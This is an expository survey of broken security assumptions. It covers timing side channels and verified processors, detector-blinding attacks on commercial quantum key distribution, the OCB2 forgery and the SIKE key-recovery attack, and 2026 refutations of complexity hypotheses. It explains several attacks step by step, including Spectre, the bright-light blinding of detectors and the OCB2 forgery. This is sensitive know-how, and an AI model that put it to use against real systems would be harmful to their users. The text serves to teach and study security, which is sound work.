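Software on a server faces attackers who cannot attach a resistor but can measure time, either over the network or from another program on the same machine. Programmers protect it by writing constant-time code, which follows three rules:

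- Never branch on a secret.
- Never use a secret to choose a memory address, since recently used data sits in a fast memory called a cache and loads sooner.
- Never give a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs.

Square-and-multiply breaks the rule on branching. In the leakage model behind these rules, the attacker sees every branch, every memory address and the inputs of every variable-time instruction, but nothing else.

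Amazon's s2n library shows how hard it is to control timing by testing alone. It had about 6,000 lines of code and had undergone three outside security evaluations when Amazon released it in 2015. Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson, two of the researchers who had attacked SSH, then found a timing leak in the code that decrypts TLS traffic. Amazon repaired the leak, but Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues reported in *Verifiable side-channel security of cryptographic implementations* (2016) that a bug in the repair made the countermeasure useless, although random delays elsewhere still protected the complete library. They then wrote their own version of this code, with a machine-checked proof that the sequence of program steps and memory addresses does not depend on secrets. They relied on "the wisdom of practitioners" for the leakage model itself, and later attacks showed that parts of that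 wisdom were false.

The Spectre attack of 2018 refuted the belief that *a program leaks only through the instructions it is supposed to execute*. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives a short program that is open to it:

```
if (input < A.size)
    y = A[input]
    z = B[y]
```

The program reads list A only if the input is within range. To save time, a modern processor predicts the outcome of this check and continues before the check is finished. The attacker supplies valid inputs until the processor predicts that the next will also be valid, then supplies one that is too large. The processor reads a secret beyond the end of A and uses it to select which part of list B to read. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but that part of B stays in the cache. By timing later reads, the attacker can work out which part it was, and so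 the secret. When Kocher and colleagues, who discovered the attack, demonstrated it on an Intel laptop processor, their unoptimised code read about 10 kilobytes of secret data per second.

Hertzbleed exploits the way Intel and AMD processors adjust their clock speed to stay within power limits. Power consumption depends on the data being processed, as differential power analysis had shown, so a program that always takes the same number of clock cycles can still take different amounts of time on different data. In 2022 Yingchen Wang and colleagues used this to attack two constant-time implementations of SIKE, then a candidate for standardisation. They recovered the full key in 36 hours from one and 89 hours from the other by timing a server's responses instead of measuring its power consumption, so they didn't need physical access to the machine.

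Another assumption in the model was that *the timing of memory access depends on addresses and never on the values stored there*. Apple's M-series processors have a prefetcher, a unit that loads data before the program needs it. If this prefetcher finds a value in memory that looks like an address, it loads whatever is at that address. In the GoFetch attack of 2024, Boru Chen and colleagues chose inputs that made an intermediate value look like an address only if their guess about the key was right, then checked the cache to see whether the prefetcher had loaded anything from that address. On an M1 they extracted a 2,048-bit RSA key in under an hour and a Diffie-Hellman key in about two hours. They also broke implementations of Kyber and Dilithium, two schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

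Compilers can undo constant-time code. Programmers often check that the source code follows the rules and trust that the compiled program has the same branches. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that some versions of the Clang compiler turned a branch-free line in Kyber's reference code into a branch on a secret bit. Purnal recovered a complete key in less than ten minutes by timing decryption. Kocher had already named compiler optimisations and caches as obstacles to fixed-time software in 1996.

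### Leakage contracts

Programmers have to guess at such things because the official description of a processor, its instruction set, defines what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. A hardware-software leakage contract lists what an attacker may learn from each instruction. Reineke gives the example of a processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract under which division leaks its divisor is sound for this processor. A contract under which division leaks only the number being divided is unsound, because it treats dividing by 0 and dividing by 42 alike even though they take different times.

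A processor satisfies a contract if an attacker cannot distinguish any two runs of a program that start with the processor's caches and predictors in the same state and leak the same information under the contract. A program is secure under the contract if changing its secrets never changes what it leaks under the contract. When both conditions hold, the attacker learns nothing about the secrets from the real processor. Processor designers can prove the first condition and programmers the second, independently of each other. Spectre showed that existing processors did not satisfy the contract that constant-time programmers had assumed.

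Researchers have verified several small open-source processors against such contracts, including Ibex and a simple design that executes instructions out of order. Most of this work uses automatic tools that assume the processor computes correct results, so the processor's design stays in the trusted computing base.

### What Granite proves

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, drop that assumption. They prove in Rocq that a processor both computes correctly and leaks only what its contract allows. Their processor has a single core that handles instructions in four overlapping stages. It predicts branches and supports interrupts and communication with other devices, and it runs a selection of instructions from RISC-V, an open instruction set. The attacker sees the control signals on its external connection in every clock cycle. The theorem is that these signals are a function of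 public information and the leaks in the contract:

signals after n cycles = f(n, public data, permitted leaks)

The function f can be anything, so designers can change the timing as long as secrets do not affect it. For example, the multiplier may finish early if one of its inputs is zero, because the contract lists whether an input is zero as a leak. HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, instead assumes that multiplication always takes the same time. Lau and colleagues point out that this is false on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors.

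The proof compares the processor with a shadow copy that never receives the secrets and whose data memory holds dummy values such as zeros. When the real processor takes a branch or uses a memory address, the copy receives that branch or address, because the contract permits it to leak. Lau and her co-authors prove that the copy's signals match the real processor's in every cycle of every possible run, so the timing cannot depend on anything the copy lacks. This rules out Spectre and any similar attack on this processor, including undiscovered ones.

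An instruction set usually leaves open after which instruction a processor responds to an interrupt. A processor could therefore respond immediately if a secret bit is 1 and later if it is 0. This would leak the bit but still satisfy an ordinary correctness proof, because the instruction set allows both responses. Granite requires the point at which the processor responds to depend only on public information.

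The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register, so anything a program writes to that register can affect what an observer sees. The original contract did not list this as a leak, and neither did an earlier proof about constant-time software for RISC-V. Lau and her co-authors could not complete the proof until they added the leak to the contract. This supports Chlipala's earlier case for verifying hardware and software together.

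They then joined the processor proof to a program. They compiled an existing C implementation of the Salsa20 cipher with a standard compiler and ran a verified checker on the resulting machine code, which took less than a second. The combined theorem covers the program running on the processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler to preserve constant-time behaviour. The contract also drops out of the trusted computing base, which still contains:

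- the definition of what the attacker can observe
- a simplified model of the memory system
- a model of the outside world
- Rocq's proof checker
- a 200-line program that translates the design into SystemVerilog, the language that chip-making tools read

The model of the memory system is the weakest item. It assumes that memory response time may depend on addresses but not on the values stored, and GoFetch exploited a processor for which that is false. Attaching a prefetcher like Apple's to this core would invalidate the guarantee without changing any verified part. The guarantee also doesn't cover Hertzbleed, because Granite's attacker measures time in clock cycles. If the clock itself sped up or slowed down with the data, the theorem would remain true and the secret would still leak. Lau and her co-authors state that they trust the memory model and exclude power consumption and timing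 within a cycle.

The processor is also far simpler than those in phones and servers. It has one core, runs one thread and cannot modify its own program. Standard tools can turn the design into a circuit for a programmable chip, but nobody has tested it in a complete system. The method may extend beyond this design. Adding branch prediction took less than a day and required no change to the specification, and the same specification worked for a second processor with a different structure.

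### Commercial processors

Manufacturers keep their designs secret, so outside researchers cannot prove anything about them, and Reineke doubts that current methods could handle their complexity even inside the companies. Researchers test the chips instead. A tool called Revizor generates random programs and pairs of inputs that should look identical under a contract, runs each program on a real chip with both inputs and looks for differences. This approach has uncovered several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the same idea to open designs before they are manufactured, when faults are still cheap to correct.

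ARM and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has a similar extension. Setting ARM's mode on Apple's M3 also disables the prefetcher used in the GoFetch attack, but setting it on the M1 or M2 does not. These timing guarantees are narrower than a leakage contract because they do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, which Spectre exploits. Expressing them precisely as contracts is one of the open problems Reineke lists for the field.

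## Quantum key distribution: attacks on detectors that the proofs assumed ideal

A one-time pad needs a random key as long as the message, and somebody has to deliver that key in secret. Quantum key distribution (QKD) creates such a key by sending very weak light through optical fibre or open air. Physicists often call its security unconditional because it follows from the laws of quantum mechanics and does not depend on a hard mathematical problem. In 2010 researchers showed that an eavesdropper with off-the-shelf lasers could control the detectors in two commercial systems and copy the whole key unnoticed.

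### The BB84 protocol

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the best-known protocol, BB84, in 1984. The sender, Alice, encodes each bit in the polarisation of a photon, using one of two bases. In the upright basis, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the diagonal basis, the two slanted directions mean 0 and 1. As Alfassi, Gelles and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations*, describe it, the ideal protocol runs as follows:

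1. Alice picks a random bit and a random basis for each photon and sends it to the receiver, Bob.
2. Bob measures each photon in a basis that he also picks at random. If it matches Alice's, he gets her bit. Otherwise his result is random.
3. Alice and Bob announce their bases over a public channel, but not their bits, and discard every round in which the bases differ.
4. They compare a random sample of the remaining bits. If too many disagree, they abandon the key.
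5. They correct the remaining errors and compress the string into a shorter one, which removes whatever an eavesdropper may have learned.

Quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown photon state perfectly. The eavesdropper, Eve, can measure each photon and send Bob a replacement, but she has to guess the basis, and she guesses wrong half the time. When she does, Bob's result is random even if he uses Alice's basis, so it is wrong half the time. About a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will therefore disagree. If Eve measures only 4% of the photons, the error rate is about 1%.

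The error rate thus limits what Eve can know. For very long keys, Andriolo, Vasquez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections*, give the number of secret bits per round as

r = H(A|E) − H(A|B)

Here H(A|E) is Eve's uncertainty about Alice's bit and H(A|B) is Bob's. In ideal BB84 with error rate Q, each bit that survives step 3 yields 1 − 2h(Q) secret bits, where h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q). This is about 0.43 at an error rate of 5% and falls to zero at about 11%.

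A finished key has a finite length, so its security is never perfect. Proofs bound the probability that Alice and Bob end up with different keys, and the distance between the real situation and one in which the key is perfectly random and Eve knows nothing about it. QKD is information-theoretically secure in the sense that, if these two bounds add up to 10⁻¹⁰, nobody can tell the real key from an ideal one with an advantage above 10⁻¹⁰, however powerful their computer.

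### What the proofs assume

Arslan, Al-Kuwari and colleagues (2025), in *Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution*, name three main assumptions: quantum mechanics is correct, the laboratories are secure, and the devices behave as the proofs model them. In more detail, a proof of BB84 needs all of these:

- Quantum mechanics is correct.
- Alice's source emits one photon at a time, in the intended state and independently of earlier rounds.
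- Bob's detectors respond to incoming light as the model describes.
- Nothing leaks out of either laboratory, and Eve cannot probe the equipment inside.
- Alice and Bob choose their bits and bases at random.
- Eve can listen to the public channel but cannot forge messages on it.

Only the first is a law of physics. The others concern equipment and the people who run it.

The assumption about sources failed first. Most systems use weak laser pulses, which sometimes contain two photons. Eve can keep one of the two and measure it after Alice announces the basis, without causing errors. According to Alfassi and colleagues, this attack showed that all QKD experiments until around 2000 were insecure. Cryptographers countered it with decoy states, in which Alice randomly varies the brightness of her pulses so that selective interference shows up in the statistics. The two-photon attack needed equipment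 that nobody could build. An attack on detector timing did work on a modified commercial system, but it gave Eve only partial information about the key, and only in 4% of her attempts.

### The blinding attack of 2010

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, tested two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505. Both detect photons with avalanche photodiodes. Above the diode's breakdown voltage, in Geiger mode, a single photon sets off an avalanche of current, which the electronics register as a click. Below that voltage, in linear mode, the current is proportional to the brightness of the light, and only a bright pulse causes a click. To reduce false clicks, both systems keep the diode just below breakdown and raise the voltage by about 3 volts for a brief moment, called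 a gate, when a photon is due.

Steady bright light drives current through the diode and a resistor in its power supply. The resistor takes up part of the voltage, so the diode stays below breakdown even during a gate and no longer responds to single photons. In Clavis2 this took 397 microwatts for one detector and 765 microwatts for the other. Removing the resistor would not have helped, because 4 to 10 milliwatts of light heats the diode enough to raise its breakdown voltage above the voltage applied during a gate.

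Eve can now decide what Bob detects:

1. She intercepts Alice's photons and measures them in random bases, using a copy of Bob's apparatus.
2. She adds a bright pulse to the blinding light, prepared in the basis she used and carrying the bit she found.
3. If Bob measures in the same basis, his optics send the whole pulse to one detector, which clicks and gives him Eve's bit. If he uses the other basis, the pulse splits equally between the two detectors and neither half is bright enough for a click.

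For this to work every time, a pulse that always triggers either detector must be less than twice as bright as one that never triggers either. Clavis2 met this condition. Its less sensitive detector always fired at 932 microwatts and its more sensitive one never fired at 647, a ratio of about 1.44.

In an ordinary interception, errors come from rounds in which Eve chose the wrong basis and Bob the right one. Here Bob's detectors register nothing in those rounds, so the photons seem to have been lost. He misses half of Eve's pulses, but he expects far greater losses in the fibre, and his detectors rarely register more than half of the single photons that reach them. After Alice and Bob discard the mismatched rounds, Eve has the same bits as Bob. She then listens to their public discussion and applies the same corrections. The measured error rate can be zero, and the BB84 formula then gives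 one secret bit per bit kept, even though Eve knows them all.

Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors in the commercial systems, and they designed the rest of the eavesdropping apparatus but did not build it. There is little doubt that the full attack would work, since Gerhardt and others had already run a complete attack of this kind on a 290-metre experimental link.

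The proofs remained true, because Eve never copied a photon and did measure half of them in the wrong basis. She could hide her failures because the detectors responded to bright light in a way the model did not include. That response follows from the physics of a particular circuit, so physical law can guarantee the security of a device only if somebody has described that device correctly. The same would hold for AI guarantees based on physical law. The proofs explicitly assumed that the devices match the model, but did not identify this particular mismatch.

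### Could Bob simply look for the bright light?

Xiao Tang, who led quantum communications work at the US standards institute NIST, disputed the claim that the attack leaves no trace. In Route Fifty's *Quantum crypto products cracked by researchers*, he argued that Eve's interception should noticeably raise Bob's error rate, and that Bob could detect the laser light with extra equipment.

The argument about errors is correct for ordinary interception but not for this attack, because the rounds that would contain the errors produce no clicks. The second argument is better, and Lydersen and colleagues wrote that a power meter at Bob's entrance seemed adequate to prevent blinding. They added that a security proof would have to include the meter's readings, and that near the transition between the two modes, Eve might control a detector with pulses too faint for the meter to detect. Adding a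 power meter also adds another device that has to work as described.

### A patch and its proof both fail

ID Quantique received a confidential report of the problem in 2009 and proposed a countermeasure the next year, in which Bob would vary the efficiency of his detectors at random. Eve would not know the current efficiency setting, so the detector clicks she caused would not change with it.

In *Testing random-detector-efficiency countermeasure in a commercial system reveals a breakable unrealistic assumption*, Huang, Sajeed and colleagues (2016) tested the version of the countermeasure that ID Quantique released in 2014. The system left out 2% of the detector gates at random and counted any clicks at those moments. After 15 such clicks over its lifetime, it shut down until the factory serviced it. Two members of the research team worked at ID Quantique and had built the patch, but they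 took no part in the tests.

The patch worked against the original attack, in which the bright pulse arrives just after the gate. A pulse of 720 femtojoules always caused a click after a gate, but one of about 710 could cause a click when the gate was missing, which left Eve almost no margin for error. The testers then moved the pulse into the gate. Even a blinded diode responds more strongly at the gate's higher voltage, so the pulse caused a click when the gate was present and none when it was absent. Eve only had to set the energy to within about 15%.

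Lim and colleagues had already proposed a stronger version, with a proof, in *Random Variation of Detector Efficiency* (2014). Bob switches between two efficiencies, η₁ and η₂, neither of them zero, and measures the click rates R₁ and R₂. The proof estimates Eve's influence from

(η₁R₂ − η₂R₁) / (η₁ − η₂)

Suppose the efficiencies are 20% and 10%. Photons that Eve hasn't tampered with might give click rates of 2% and 1%, and the result is zero. If a blinded detector clicks 2% of the time at either setting, the result is 2%, so Bob has to assume that Eve caused every click.

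Lim and colleagues' proof explicitly assumes that a blinded detector's response does not depend on its efficiency setting. ID Quantique's hardware could not switch between two settings quickly enough, so Huang and colleagues set up the full countermeasure by hand. They found that the click rate under attack could follow the efficiency setting, which makes Eve's influence appear to be zero. *A generalized efficiency mismatch attack to bypass detection-scrambling countermeasure* (2021) describes an attack that defeats another countermeasure, which randomly swaps the detectors' roles.

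### Taking the detectors out of the trusted part

Measurement-device-independent protocols, first proposed in 2012, do not require trust in any detector. Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them, which measures each pair jointly and announces the result. A successful measurement shows whether the two bits are equal or opposite, but not what they are, and Bob flips his bit if necessary to match Alice's. Eve may own the station and blind its detectors, but if she announces false results, Alice and Bob find errors when they compare a sample of their bits.

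This removes a whole assumption instead of guessing how an attacked detector will respond. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The practical issues of side-channel-secure quantum key distribution*, call such protocols completely immune to attacks on the detection side. But Alice and Bob now each have a source to protect, and researchers have found several ways to attack sources:

- In a Trojan-horse attack, Eve shines light into the source and reads its settings from the reflections.
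- In laser seeding, she injects light into the laser so that its pulses no longer have the random phase that the proof assumes.
- With a powerful laser, she can damage a component that protects the source.

Vadim Makarov, who worked on the 2010 attack, and colleagues used a laser to damage equipment based on ID Quantique's. As Physics World's *Lasers burn holes in quantum security systems* (2015) reports, Alice's monitoring detector was supposed to raise an alarm if someone sent in bright light. The team disconnected the fibre during a recalibration and burned the detector with a laser of at least 1.7 watts for up to 30 seconds. In all six trials this opened the way to a Trojan-horse attack, and in three of them key distribution continued normally after the team reconnected the fibre. In a separate system that sends light through open air, they widened a protective pinhole from 25 to about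 150 micrometres. Even if engineers measure every part correctly, their model can therefore become false later, because Eve can change the parts.

The side-channel-secure protocol that Jiang and colleagues study requires only upper limits on the brightness of Alice's and Bob's pulses, not a complete description of the light. Earlier proofs for this protocol assumed that each pulse was independent of the settings for the others and that Eve could not probe the laboratory. Jiang and colleagues weaken both assumptions. Each pulse may depend on the one before it, and reflected light hardly reduces the key if its intensity stays below 10⁻⁶. Enough optical isolation can push the reflections below 10⁻¹⁸ per pulse, but only while the isolating components remain intact.

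### Device-independent protocols

Device-independent protocols go further and test the devices while they run. In each round, Alice's and Bob's devices receive random input bits x and y, and each returns an output bit. The outputs should differ when x and y are both 1 and match otherwise. Devices whose answers are fixed in advance can succeed in at most three of the four cases, or 75%. Measurements on entangled particles can succeed about 85% of the time. A success rate above 75% shows that the answers did not all exist beforehand, so Eve cannot have a complete copy, whoever built the devices.

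Blinding fails here because Alice and Bob have to count rounds without a click instead of discarding them. The same rule makes the protocols hard to run, since ordinary photon losses quickly make the score too low. Experimenters therefore often entangle atoms or ions and begin a round only after a signal confirms that the entanglement has succeeded.

The remaining assumptions are:

- Quantum mechanics is correct.
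- The inputs are random and independent of the devices and of Eve.
- The devices cannot send each other unauthorised signals.
- No secret information leaves the laboratories.
- The public channel is authentic, and the ordinary computers that process the results work correctly.

A device that stored the key and later transmitted it by radio would violate the fourth assumption, however well it scored. Ordinary QKD equipment can also leak information through radio emissions, as other computers do.

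Arslan and colleagues still described low efficiency and poor scalability as major obstacles to device-independent QKD in 2025. The first experiments, in 2022, had covered no more than a few hundred metres. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026) extends this greatly, but at 100 kilometres of fibre the experimenters found a positive key rate only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. At 11 kilometres they estimated a finite-key rate of 0.112 bits for each of 1.2 million entangled pairs, collected over 624 hours. That is about 134,000 bits in total, or one bit every 17 seconds. *Towards Global Quantum Key Distribution* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary QKD has reached 110 million bits per second. Device-independent QKD therefore works over useful distances but is far too slow for general use. Researchers continue to work on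 other designs, such as the pairing of an ion with a distant photon detector in *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026).

The repairs differ greatly in how much they shorten the list of assumptions:

| Repair | Assumption removed | Main assumptions left |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gates (2014) | None | Ideal source and detectors, isolated laboratories |
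| Two efficiencies, with proof | None; a claim about blinded detectors replaces ideal behaviour | The same, plus that claim, which is false |
| Measurement-device-independent | Everything about the detectors | Known sources, isolated laboratories |
| Side-channel-secure | The same, and most of the description of the source | Limits on brightness, reflections and links between pulses |
| Device-independent | The inner workings of sources and detectors | Isolated laboratories, random inputs, no signalling |

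Measurement-device-independent protocols offer the best trade-off today, since they close the most damaging loophole without the very low key rates of device-independent protocols. Every repair still requires isolated laboratories, although the side-channel-secure protocol lets engineers measure part of that requirement.

### Proofs for imperfect devices

Physicists had published security proofs for some imperfect devices by 2004. Andriolo and colleagues review newer methods that cover more kinds of imperfection. In these methods, a computer searches all attacks consistent with the measured data and the description of the devices, and calculates the most an eavesdropper could know about the key. Other techniques extend the result to keys of finite length and to attacks that treat many rounds together. By combining the two, cryptographers can shorten the key to account for a device's imperfections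 instead of assuming the device is ideal.

These proofs only cover imperfections that someone has identified and described. A proof that allows for a detector with 20% efficiency does not cover one that has left Geiger mode. Alfassi and colleagues therefore propose "quantum fuzzing", feeding a device unusual inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. They argue that it could have revealed the blinding attack to someone who knew little about the device. This is easier to say in hindsight, but much brighter light is an obvious input to try.

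Some systems have a more basic problem. Zhang and colleagues report that two widely used protocols, coherent-one-way and differential-phase-shift, are vulnerable to general attacks. For coherent-one-way, the secure key rate is at best proportional to the square of the fraction of light that arrives, so halving the light that arrives cuts the rate to about a quarter.

### The position of government agencies

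Britain's National Cyber Security Centre will not support QKD for government or military use. Its *Quantum networking technologies*, published in August 2025, accepts that QKD has provable security, but only "given a model of operation". QKD also cannot verify the identity of the other party. For that, users need either secret keys shared in advance, which are hard to manage in large networks, or post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems believed to be hard even for quantum computers. Post-quantum cryptography can also distribute keys by itself, and the agency recommends it as the main defence. It advises other organisations not to rely on QKD alone.

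The US National Security Agency takes the same view. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* cites the attacks on commercial systems and the risk that someone could block communication by disturbing the line. The agency does not expect to approve any QKD product for national security systems unless these limitations are overcome. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an October 2026 statement kept this position and added that the security of certified equipment can erode in the field. The laser-damage experiments support that concern. In the same month, NSA (2026) confirmed that all new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. Every use of QKD identified in a research report for the UK government was still a research project, a testbed or a pilot.

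The agencies' choice is sensible for most users, but it replaces assumptions about devices with an assumption about mathematics. Someone who records post-quantum traffic today can decrypt it decades later if the underlying problem turns out to be easy, whereas Eve can blind a QKD detector only if she is on the line while Alice and Bob are making the key.

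## Wrong proofs and false hardness assumptions: OCB2, SIKE and the findings of 2026

In the attacks on SSH, masked chips and photon detectors, the theorems stayed true, but the equipment did something the model left out. The mathematics can also fail. The proof for OCB2, an encryption standard, contained a mistake. The proof for SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, was sound but assumed that a certain problem was hard, and it turned out to be easy. Both schemes can be broken as mathematically specified, so even a perfectly built device would have been vulnerable. In 2026 AI systems refuted several hardness hypotheses that computer scientists had relied on for decades, and found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet.

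### A mistake in the proof of OCB2

OCB2 uses a block cipher to encrypt long messages and compute their authentication tags at the same time. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and ISO adopted it as a standard in 2009. In October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu's *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* showed how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption.

The sender starts by encrypting a nonce, a number used only once, which gives a secret value L. From L the sender derives a mask for each block: 2L for the first, 4L for the second, and so on. Addition in this arithmetic is exclusive or, so 6L equals 4L ⊕ 2L. If E is the block cipher with the secret key, the sender encrypts every block but the last as

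Cᵢ = mask ⊕ E(mask ⊕ Mᵢ)

For the last block, the sender encrypts the block's length, ℓ, and leaves out the outer mask:

C = M ⊕ E(mask ⊕ ℓ)

If all blocks are full, the tag is E(3 × mask ⊕ S), where the mask is that of the last block and S is the exclusive or of all the message blocks. The forgery takes four steps:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two full blocks, the first of which is simply ℓ. The sender transmits C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ) and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ).
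2. The attacker, who knows M₂, computes M₂ ⊕ C₂, which is E(4L ⊕ ℓ). The attacker then sends the receiver a single block, C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with the same nonce and with E(4L ⊕ ℓ) as the tag.
3. The receiver treats this block as the last one, computes E(2L ⊕ ℓ) and recovers the message 2L ⊕ ℓ.
4. The receiver computes the expected tag, E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ). This equals E(4L ⊕ ℓ), so the forgery passes.

Rogaway had proved that a scheme can safely mask both the cipher's input and output in some places and only the input in others, provided that it never uses the same mask in both ways. The proof for OCB2 relied on this result, although OCB2 does not meet the condition. An honest sender never violates the condition, but an attacker can by submitting a ciphertext of a different length under an old nonce. The mask 2L then covers both input and output in the real message and only the input in the forged one. Masking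 the cipher's output for the last block too would stop this attack.

The forged message in this example is gibberish, but with more encryptions an attacker can forge messages of their choice. Inoue and Minematsu at first thought that OCB2 still kept messages secret. By mid-November, Bertram Poettering had found an attack on secrecy, and Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, had extended it to recover whole messages when the attacker can have other messages encrypted and decrypted. ISO removed OCB2 from its standards in 2019. These attacks do not work on the related modes OCB1 and OCB3.

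The error remained for almost fourteen years, nine of them in an international standard. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". The attack needs only a few XOR operations, and anyone who suspected a flaw could have tested it in an afternoon. Inoue and Minematsu write that people widely believed OCB2 to be secure because of its proofs. That belief probably explains why so few looked for a flaw, and it shows how a wrong proof can be worse than no proof.

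A proof assistant would very likely have caught this mistake, because it requires users to prove that a result's conditions hold before they apply it. Tools for checking cryptographic proofs by machine appeared only later in the decade, but somebody could have used them before 2018. They would not have helped with SSH, because the 2002 theorem was true of its model, which left out fragmented packets. They also cannot establish that the underlying block cipher is strong, and machine-checked software has had bugs outside the verified part.

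### SIKE and its auxiliary points

SIKE's proof had no such mistake. The scheme builds on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. It uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them, and isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another that respect this addition. In SIDH two people agree on a key as follows:

1. They start from a public curve E₀, with two public points for each of them.
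2. Alice takes a secret path of small isogenies from E₀ to a curve E_A, and Bob takes one to E_B.
3. Alice publishes E_A and the places on it to which her path carries Bob's two points. Bob does the same for hers.
4. Each uses the points received to retrace their own path from the other's curve. The two paths end at equivalent curves, from which both compute the key.

Bob needs the extra points in step 3, called auxiliary points, to continue his path from E_A. Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, distinguishes two problems. In the plain isogeny problem, an attacker has two curves and must find an isogeny between them. In SIDH, the attacker also has the auxiliary points and the size of the isogeny. SIKE's proof explicitly assumed that nobody could compute the key from all of this public information.

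The best general attacks then known took about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer and p^(1/6) on a quantum computer, where p is the prime that defines the arithmetic. For the smallest proposed version, with a 434-bit p, they took about 2¹⁰⁸ and 2⁷² steps. On 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition. By 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had posted a program that found the secret key in about an hour.

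Their attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers followed. The attacker guesses one step of the secret path and uses the auxiliary points to build a map that starts from a pair of curves. The map ends at another pair of curves if the guess is right, and almost certainly at a surface that does not split into two curves if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore confirm each step before guessing the next. The secret path in the 434-bit version has 137 steps with about three choices each, so the attacker runs a few hundred tests instead of searching some 3¹³⁷ paths.

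Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, quotes times of 4 and 6 minutes for two small versions that Microsoft had set as public challenges, the larger with a prize of $50,000. Onuki lists the times for the versions submitted to NIST:

| Version | NIST security level | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
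| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Larger keys could not make the scheme secure. Going from the smallest version to the largest should have made an attack about 2⁷⁹ times harder, but it made this one only 20 times slower.

Earlier attacks that exploited the auxiliary points had been warnings. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, list one on versions in which Alice's and Bob's paths differ greatly in length, and another on people who reuse a key in plain SIDH. The plain isogeny problem survived the 2022 attack, so designers can still build on it if they publish no auxiliary points. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which describes a faster, independently discovered version of the attack, suggests that the method may also be useful for building new schemes.

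### Hypotheses refuted in 2026

SIKE's reduction is still valid, but it now proves only that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving an easy problem. A reduction bases confidence in a new scheme on the hardness of a mathematical problem. We usually believe the problem is hard because many able people have tried to solve it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on who has tried, and since 2025 AI systems have been trying too.

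Computer scientists also use reductions outside cryptography, to explain why they cannot find faster algorithms. Two of their favourite starting points were:

- **3SUM:** do any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero? The textbook method takes about n² steps.
- **All-pairs shortest paths:** how long is the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points? The textbook method takes about n³ steps.

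The corresponding hypotheses held that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the smaller exponent by itself saves less than 2% of the steps, and the algorithm's fixed overhead is enormous. The theoretical consequences for a problem depend on how it was connected to the two hypotheses. A reduction showing that problem B is at least as hard as problem A also turns any algorithm for B into an algorithm for A. Problems equivalent to shortest paths, such as finding the second-shortest route or measuring how much two tree-shaped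 data structures differ, therefore became slightly easier at once. So did the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

Other problems were only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths. One example is deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line. Nobody has found a faster algorithm for it yet, but the main evidence that none exists is gone. Many results about networks that change over time have also lost their main support, as has a proof that certain methods for updating the inverse of a matrix are the best possible when answers must come quickly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome a success for their field, since "the hypotheses were made to be tested". That is fair for a theory of algorithms, where a refutation produces faster programs, but a cryptographer whose hypothesis fails can no longer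 rely on the cipher built on it.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published another. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, with at most three variables in each condition. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

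Theorists had a weaker hypothesis, from 1990, to fall back on. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many results survive under it. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through all n points of a flat network takes time exponential in √n, or n^0.5. The weaker hypothesis still rules out any algorithm whose time is exponential in n^0.49. The paper also discusses what to assume if the weaker hypothesis fails.

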